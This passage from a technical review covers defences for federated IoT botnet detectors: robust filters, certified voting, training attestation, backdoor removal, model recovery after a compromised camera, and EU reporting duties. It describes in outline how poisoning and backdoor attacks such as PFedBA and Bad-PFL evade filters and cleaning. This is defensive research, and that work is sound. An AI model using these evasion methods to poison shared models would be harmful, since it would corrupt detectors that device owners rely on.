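In the tests, the attack success rate against RIFLE was 16% on CIFAR-10 and 19% on CIFAR-100. RIFLE wrongly rejected 5% of honest clients on CIFAR-10 and 7% on CIFAR-100, where another method rejected 23%. The comparison did not include Krum, the median or the trimmed mean. Two of the three methods it included are weak baselines because they are mainly ways of choosing or grouping clients on uneven data.

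RIFLE needs 3.5 megabytes of traffic per client per round, compared with 44 for ordinary training of a ResNet-18 network. Arefijamal and colleagues also state that it cuts the time to train VGG-19, a large image network, from over 600 days to 1.39 hours on a typical IoT device. It does this by training a small model on the device and leaving VGG-19 to the server. VGG-19's 143.7 million parameters take up about 575 megabytes, so a sensor still could not run the finished model.

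*FedSecure* (Alkazaz, 2026) tests a filter on two datasets of IoT network traffic, which are closer to the botnet detector's data than images are. The server uses DBSCAN, which finds dense clusters and labels isolated points as outliers. DBSCAN doesn't need trusted data or an estimate of the number of attackers. With α = 0.1 and 40% of clients hostile, FedSecure reached an F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for Krum.

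FedSecure then gives honest updates more weight the closer they are to the typical one. Alkazaz intends this to reduce the influence of honest clients with skewed data. That is a disadvantage for an operator who needs to protect thermostats as well as cameras. The attacks tested were false labels, a backdoor and random noise, none of which imitates honest updates.

RobustPFL, from Chen and colleagues, moves the decision from a single server to a committee of participants, which coordinates the aggregation through a blockchain. This reduces the damage that one dishonest server can do, but it requires an honest committee.

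### Voting with a provable guarantee

Unlike a filter, voting can work without recognizing hostile updates. The server divides the clients into separate groups and trains one model per group. Every group's model classifies each record, and the most common answer becomes the final classification.

One hostile client can corrupt only its own group's model. At worst, it moves one vote from the correct answer to the strongest wrong answer, which reduces the lead by two. If the correct answer leads by at least $2m$ votes, $m$ hostile clients cannot change the result. Suppose 15 of 20 models classify a record as botnet traffic and five as ordinary. The lead is ten votes, so up to five hostile clients cannot change the answer, though the tie-breaking rule may lower that limit to four. Certified accuracy for $m$ attackers is the share of test records classified correctly with a large enough lead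 to withstand them.

Nakada and colleagues designed CARVY-FL to improve how clients are grouped. Existing systems form groups at random, so a group may lack entire classes. CARVY-FL uses each client's first update to estimate which clients have similar data, then spreads those clients over different groups. In a test on handwritten digits with 50 training images per client, certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five hostile clients, compared with only two when groups were random. A single shared model had almost no certified accuracy with even one hostile client.

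However, the better grouping weakens the guarantee. A hostile client can manipulate its first update to influence which group it joins. Because the clustering uses all clients' updates together, the hostile client might also change where the server places others. The proof takes the groups as given, so it doesn't cover this attack. Random groups based on fixed client identities avoid the problem, as long as an attacker cannot choose identities or create extra ones.

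Voting works well with secure aggregation because the server needs only each group's average. CARVY-FL loses part of this advantage because its server has to see the first updates individually.

After training, each client has to run all 20 models to take part in the vote, although it trains only its own group's model. With the 6.7-megabyte network, that requires 133 megabytes of storage and 20 times the usual computation for each prediction. A gateway could store and run the models for a group of sensors. The vote also produces one common classifier, without personalization. With 20 groups, the guarantee can never cover more than ten hostile clients, so it no longer applies if all 20 cameras of a flawed hardware model turn hostile.

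### How realistic the tests are

The experiments behind DP2Guard, RIFLE and CARVY-FL differ in how hard the attacker tries.

| Scheme | Attacks | Attacker's knowledge of the defence | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP2Guard | False labels and three untargeted attacks on updates | In one attack, the rule and all honest updates; in two, the honest updates but not the rule | Workstation with four RTX 4090 graphics cards |
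| RIFLE | False labels, and noise or a fixed shift in the answers | None used to tune the attack | Computing cluster with an RTX 3090 graphics card |
| CARVY-FL | Backdoor with enlarged updates | Attackers spread over as many groups as possible, but did not manipulate the grouping | One machine simulating 100 clients |

None of these tests ran on edge devices. DP2Guard's tests also included no backdoor attacks, so they provide little evidence about the attack that matters most for the botnet detector.

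Such gaps are common. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences from leading venues. Around 30% tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which even undefended models resist many attacks, and 40% used simple attacks. A stronger test adds a harmful change to the average honest update and makes it as large as the filter will accept. The attacker that sends −0.8 in the worked example does this.

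The most relevant survey for edge systems is *A Systematic Review on the Practicality of Poisoning Defenses in Federated IoT Systems*, in which Agbemenu, Tchao and colleagues analyse 140 studies. They found a clear preference for hybrid defences, which combine several kinds of protection, and a large gap between experimental assumptions and real IoT networks. Those assumptions include uniform devices and perfect network connections, according to DIPPER Lab, the research group behind the review.

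Client dropout can change how a filter behaves. Suppose the server selects ten clients, one of them an attacker, and sets the filter to tolerate one attacker. If four honest clients lose their connection, the attacker's share rises from a tenth to a sixth, and Krum scores each update by its distance to its three nearest neighbours instead of seven. If slow devices drop out most often, the remaining honest updates come mainly from fast ones, and an update from a slow device that does finish looks more unusual.

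A review of published studies can identify gaps in the research, but not which filter would fail on a particular fleet. The preference for hybrid methods also does not prove that they work better. If both filters in a hybrid reject unusual updates, they can make the same mistake, such as rejecting a legitimate thermostat because its updates are unusual.

### Matching the filter to the threat and the devices

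The table gives a starting point for each situation. With private layers, the server filters only the shared part, as in the aircraft-engine experiment.

| Situation | Filter to try first | Extra burden on devices | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two hostile devices among a hundred | Clipping, with a cap on each client's weight | None | The limit leaves room for normal updates from rare devices |
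| One flaw shared by many devices of the same model | FLTrust, separately for each device type | None | The operator has clean data from every type |
| Factory gateways, up to a fifth of them hostile | Median or Multi-Krum | None | The factories' honest updates are similar |
| Wearables, with a server that users do not trust | Secure aggregation in groups, with a median of the groups' sums | Masks and backup information for each partner | Most groups contain no attacker |
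| A need for provable protection against a few hostile clients | Voting with random groups | Storage and computing time for every group's model | Gateways or phones can run the vote, and clients cannot register false identities |

For a hundred household devices, clipping is a sensible first choice because it preserves the direction of every honest client's update and adds no work on the sensors. The operator can set the limit using each device type's update lengths from a run without attackers. If the cameras share firmware, the operator should also run a few clean cameras of its own and use their traffic as root data. A maker that already has test devices can do this cheaply, but it has to repeat the process whenever new firmware changes normal traffic.

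Before adopting any filter, the operator should run it without an attacker and count how often it rejects or shrinks the updates of each device type. A filter that drops thermostats' updates in most rounds needs a different limit or a separate comparison group. The operator should also test the filter against an attacker who knows how it works and keeps hostile updates just within what it accepts. This test should include backdoors such as PFedBA and Bad-PFL, which got past several of these filters.

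## Protecting, cleaning and recovering the models on devices

A server filter can only inspect the updates it receives. An operator can also check which device sent an update, which program produced it and whether a personalized model contains a backdoor. If these checks reveal a compromised client, the operator has to repair the models that learned from it.

### Identity, start-up and training code

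A device with a hardware-backed identity keeps a private key in a protected chip that never releases it. At enrolment, the server sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the server checks the signature against the maker's list of genuine devices. An attacker then needs a real device for each fake client. In the attack by Mozaffari and colleagues, 250 fake clients cost about $250. If each needed a $30 camera, they would cost $7,500. The identity check doesn't stop malware on a hijacked camera, because the malware can use the chip to sign the number.

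With secure boot, each piece of start-up software checks the maker's signature on the next piece before running it, so a camera refuses to run firmware that an intruder has altered. An intruder can still exploit a flaw in the genuine software once it is running. Secure boot also accepts malicious firmware if the maker signed it, which matters because some botnets infect devices before anyone buys them.

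Remote attestation lets the server check which software is running. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, extend it to the training run itself with a system called Sentinel:

1. The server sends the client the common model and a random challenge that is valid for one round.
2. Extra instructions in the training program log its jumps, calls and returns in a protected area of the processor. They also log how the program uses the training data, learning rate, gradients and parameters.
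3. The protected area signs the log together with the update and the challenge, so the client cannot reuse an old report.
4. The server checks that the program took the expected path and that, for example, only the optimizer changed the parameters. It drops any update that fails.

Sentinel reduced backdoor success to 0% in all eight test settings, while FLTrust left it as high as 49.5%. The attacks redirected the program to a malicious optimizer or replaced the finished update, which are the changes the log is designed to reveal. The paper calls the second kind "data-only", meaning that it tampers with the device's memory, not with the data the device records.

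The accuracy results are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues state that Sentinel was the most accurate under untargeted attacks, but in one test on CIFAR-10 they report 88.5% for Krum and 67.4% for Sentinel. The Krum figure is probably an error, since no other rule exceeded 69%.

| Protection | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-backed identity | Invented or copied identities | A hijacked device, or an attacker who buys real ones |
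| Secure boot | Altered firmware at start-up | Attacks on running software, or malware that the maker signed |
| Attestation of training | Altered training code, settings or updates | False sensor data, or a flaw in the protected hardware |

Sentinel makes the loaded dataset read-only, so an intruder cannot swap records during training. Like other forms of attestation, it cannot detect misleading traffic that reached the camera beforehand.

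An operator could extend the log to cover the personalization code, to confirm that a client follows the rule linking its model to the common one. But the published protocol sends each client's update to the server along with the report, so it would need changes to work with secure aggregation.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A device can also search its own model for a backdoor. Neural Cleanse does this by looking for a small change that makes the model assign almost any record to one class. For each class $t$, it solves

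$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\,t\big) + \gamma\,\lVert m\rVert_1 ,$$

where the pattern $\Delta$ contains replacement values, the mask $m$ determines how strongly they overwrite each input, and γ penalizes large masks. Suppose ten of the botnet detector's 11 classes need masks covering about 40 of the 115 numbers, while "ordinary traffic" needs only six. That class is suspicious. The device can add the reconstructed trigger to clean records, keep their correct labels, and train until the model ignores it.

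Personalization causes two problems for the mask search. A private classifier trained mostly on ordinary traffic may favour that class even without a backdoor, so a small mask can be a false alarm. The operator should compare it with the mask for an unattacked model of the same device type. The search also needs botnet records to alter until the model classifies them as ordinary. A device that has never been infected has none, so the maker would have to supply a small labelled set with the software.

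### Distillation from a cleaned teacher

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) doesn't need to find the trigger. The device copies the suspect model and trains the copy on clean records to make a teacher. It then trains the original model, the student, to classify those records correctly and to respond to them as the teacher does:

$$L_{\text{student}} = L_{\text{class}} + \beta\sum_{l}\big\lVert A_l^{\text{teacher}} - A_l^{\text{student}}\big\rVert_2 .$$

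Here $A_l$ is a normalized map of where layer $l$ responds most strongly in an image, and β sets how closely the student must match it. The botnet detector's fully connected layers have no image positions, so the operator must compare them another way, such as by the strength of each neuron's response.

The student model can't be cleaner than its teacher. In the earlier example with a single trigger weight, clean records never changed that weight, so a teacher trained on them would keep the backdoor. Attacks designed for personalization make cleaning even harder. Lyu and colleagues explain that PFedBA makes the backdoored model's decision boundaries resemble those of a clean model, which leaves little for either cleaning method to correct. Bad-PFL also largely survived cleaning on the device.

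### Using the personalized model as a reference

Two defences use what the client has already learned from its own data. One, *PerVK* (2024), combines personalized models with distillation and "virtual learning", which probably means training on artificial records that make clients' data more alike. It outperformed existing defences against backdoors on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. The method is intended for IoT applications, but both tests used images. It appeared before the PFedBA and Bad-PFL attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against either.

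*PFL-ALP* (2025) groups clients on the server, then runs NAD on each device, using the personalized model to help guide the cleaning. When 30% to 90% of clients were hostile, it lowered attack success by more than 69.4 percentage points and accuracy by less than 12.4 points.

When 90% of clients are hostile, a filter based on the majority would accept the attackers' updates, so a defence that works at that level is unusual. But a reduction of 69.4 points in the attack's success rate doesn't show how effective the backdoor remained. If the attack had succeeded 95% of the time without the defence, it would still succeed 25.6% of the time with it. Losing up to 12 points of accuracy could also leave a device less accurate than if it had trained alone, and training alone would be a simpler defence against so many attackers.

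The reference model also needs checking because, under Ditto, it can carry the same backdoor as the common model. A model the device trained entirely alone is a safer reference, provided the device's records are clean.

### Data, memory and energy on small devices

Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead of attestation on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Attestation slowed training by 9% to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%, and the server needed less than 7 milliseconds to check a report. Training itself used much more memory, between 600 and 1,450 megabytes without attestation. The software framework probably accounted for much of this, since quadrupling the number of images barely changed memory use for the smallest image network. A sensor with less than a megabyte of memory could not run this software.

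NAD requires more training. If the teacher and the student each make ten passes over 1,000 records, and running the teacher alongside the student adds a third to the student's work, the total is about 23 ordinary training passes. At the measured speeds, that takes about 24 minutes for MobileNet-v3-small, an image network made for phones, and about three minutes for the small network. If the board draws 8 watts, the two jobs use about 3.2 and 0.4 watt-hours. A smartwatch battery holds roughly 1 watt-hour, so a wearable would have to clean its model while charging or leave the work to a phone.

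Clean data may be harder for a device to obtain than energy. A thermostat with 100 unlabelled records cannot confirm that none of them came from malware, and a hijacked device cannot be trusted to clean itself. For a fleet of household devices, the maker could clean the shared part of the model on its own test devices and send it out. Each client would then only need to do the classifier reset described earlier, which takes less work than NAD but may not remove the whole backdoor.

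### Recovering after a compromise

Once the operator has confirmed that a client is compromised, the order of the steps matters:

1. Revoke the device's key, and suspend other devices with the same flaw until they have a patch.
2. Estimate the earliest time at which the intruder could have taken over, and list the rounds the device joined after that.
3. Restore the last shared model from before those rounds, and reject updates that clients computed from later versions.
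4. Retrain the shared part without the compromised client, then reset or retrain the private parts.
5. Retest every client's personalized model, with and without the trigger.

If the operator restores the model before patching the other devices, the attacker can plant the backdoor again.

The second step requires a record of which clients took part. The server can keep one even under secure aggregation, because it knows which clients it selected. *FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for clients to prove that they took part, which adds about a second per round. This suits a client that wants its contribution recognized or removed, but it would not help to trace an attacker, because clients prove their participation voluntarily and anonymously.

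Some systems restore earlier models automatically. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), clients test each new shared model on their own data. If the average loss exceeds γ times the previous round's loss, the server returns to the last approved version. In the experiments, the model sometimes failed to regain its accuracy after a severe attack, so simply continuing with honest clients may not be enough.

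This check misses backdoors, which hardly affect the loss on ordinary records, and it can miss gradual poisoning. With γ = 1.05, an attack that raises the loss by 4% per round never triggers a return, but the loss more than doubles in 20 rounds.

### Removing one client's updates

Restoring an old model also discards the honest work done since then. *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for systems that classify road conditions, instead has the server keep a running total of each client's updates. When it finds an attacker, it subtracts that client's share. If $M$ clients take part in each round and $\Delta_a^t$ is the attacker's update in round $t$, the corrected model is approximately

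$$w' = w_T - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t}\Delta_a^t .$$

Subtracting a hostile update repairs the model only approximately because honest clients respond to the poisoned model. Suppose the update sets the normal traffic level 1 unit too high, and honest training halves the error in each of the next two rounds, leaving the level 0.25 too high. Subtracting the original 1 unit then makes the level 0.75 too low, which is worse than doing nothing. Subtraction works better on a backdoor weight that honest training never changes.

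*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) presents a method that accounts for these responses. The server stores past models and updates and uses them to estimate what honest clients would have sent if the attacker had never taken part. Clients send real updates only in a short starting phase and in the final rounds, when these updates correct the estimate. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) presents a method that needs only the attacker's recent updates and a small dataset on the server. The method exaggerates the attacker's influence to remove it over a few rounds, then resumes normal training with honest clients.

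Stored updates add to the privacy risk from a curious server and take up space. With the 6.7-megabyte network, 200 rounds with ten clients per round produce 13.3 gigabytes of updates, while saving the common model after every round takes 1.3 gigabytes. *PDLRecover* (2025) avoids revealing past updates by having each client compute its own contribution to the recovery and combining the results without exposing any of them. A server that uses ordinary secure aggregation never has the individual updates, so restoring a saved model is the simplest option.

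### Why the influence persists in private layers

These methods repair the shared model, but the other clients trained their private parts alongside the compromised version. Liu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *pFedUL*, study this problem for clients that ask to have their data removed from a personalized system. Their method has three stages:

1. During training, the server estimates how sensitive each shared layer is to each client's data, using the squares of the client's updates.
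2. After the client leaves, the server changes only the layers where that client accounts for an unusually large share of the total sensitivity.
3. Every remaining client freezes the new shared part and retrains its private part for one or two passes.

In tests with 20 clients on CIFAR-10, membership inference against the departed client's data under FedRep fell from 79.1% to 51.1%, close to the 50.2% after full retraining. Removal took 574 seconds, compared with 4,826 for retraining and 1,438 for FedEraser, an older method based on stored updates. The remaining clients kept 97.5% of their accuracy on average, but only 94.8% when they skipped the last stage, so the private parts of their models depended on the old shared layers.

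The departed client in these tests was honest, so the results don't show whether the method removes a backdoor. It may not, because the formula as printed moves each selected parameter further from its value before training. If training increased a weight that responds to the trigger, the formula would increase it further. The method also limits each change to 1% of the layer's typical parameter size, which may be too little to undo a strong backdoor.

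Brief retraining of the private part may not be enough either. Suppose a server using Ditto has removed the backdoor from the common model, but a thermostat's personalized model still has a large trigger weight. Only Ditto's penalty reduces that weight. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.1, each plain training step removes 0.1% of the difference between the two models' trigger weights. Two passes over 1,000 records in batches of 32 take 64 steps and leave 94% of the backdoor weight. Replacing the personalized model with a copy of the restored common model removes the backdoor at once, and the thermostat can then personalize again.

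How to repair a poisoned model depends on the personalization method. FedRep clients can reset their classifiers. FedBN clients need to re-estimate their running averages and retrain any private scale and shift parameters. In a clustered system, the server should group the clients again, since the attacker may have influenced the original grouping. In a hypernetwork system, the server also needs to restore its descriptions of the clients, because it adjusted them during the poisoned rounds.

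### A camera found after 200 rounds

Suppose the operator of the botnet detector discovers after round 200 that one camera among its 100 devices is compromised. The server selects ten clients per round, so the camera has probably joined about 20 rounds. Its last valid attestation report dates from before round 121. Since then, it has joined eight rounds, starting with round 127.

The operator revokes the camera's key and patches the other 19 cameras of the same model. The server then restores the shared model saved after round 126. This discards 74 rounds of training, including anything the shared model learned about new botnets. If the system runs three rounds a day, repeating them takes about 25 days. Without evidence of when the break-in happened, the operator would have to restore a model from before the camera's first round, which would usually mean repeating nearly all 200 rounds.

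Every other device needs attention too, because the chance that a particular honest device was never selected after round 127, and so never received a poisoned version, is about 1 in 2,000. Waiting for random selection to deliver the restored model would be slow, so the server should send it to all clients immediately. Each device replaces its personalized model or resets the model's private part, and keeps its local records only if the device shows no sign of infection.

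For the final test, the operator recovers the trigger from the camera if possible and adds it to botnet records on every device. The trigger's success rate should be no higher than for a model trained without an attacker. The camera downloaded the restored model at the start of round 127, so the operator should also test for evasion. An attacker who kept a copy can use it to disguise traffic until retraining has changed the detectors enough that the disguise fails.

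### Reporting the compromise

A maker that sells such cameras in the EU may also have to report the attack. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those affecting products already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers report through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform was operating by November 2026, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page.

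| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

A maker becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty, according to Commission guidance cited in Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. The duty would apply if an intruder used a firmware flaw to take over cameras, but not if nobody had exploited the flaw. It is less clear whether the duty applies when a malicious owner poisons training without exploiting any flaw, but the poisoning could count as a severe incident if it impairs the detector's ability to protect important functions. The maker must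 also tell affected users and, where necessary, what they can do.

The duty falls on the manufacturer, which includes a company that sells another firm's cameras under its own brand but not a building manager who only uses them. The law applies to many connected wearables and factory gateways, but Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* notes exclusions or special rules for certain medical devices and motor vehicles. Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

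These deadlines can pass before the models recover. If the maker releases a firmware patch on 10 December, the final report on the exploited flaw is due by 24 December, but 25 days of retraining would last into January. The maker should therefore report the state of the models as well as the patch. If the intruder could read a household's records on the camera, data-protection law may require a separate notification.
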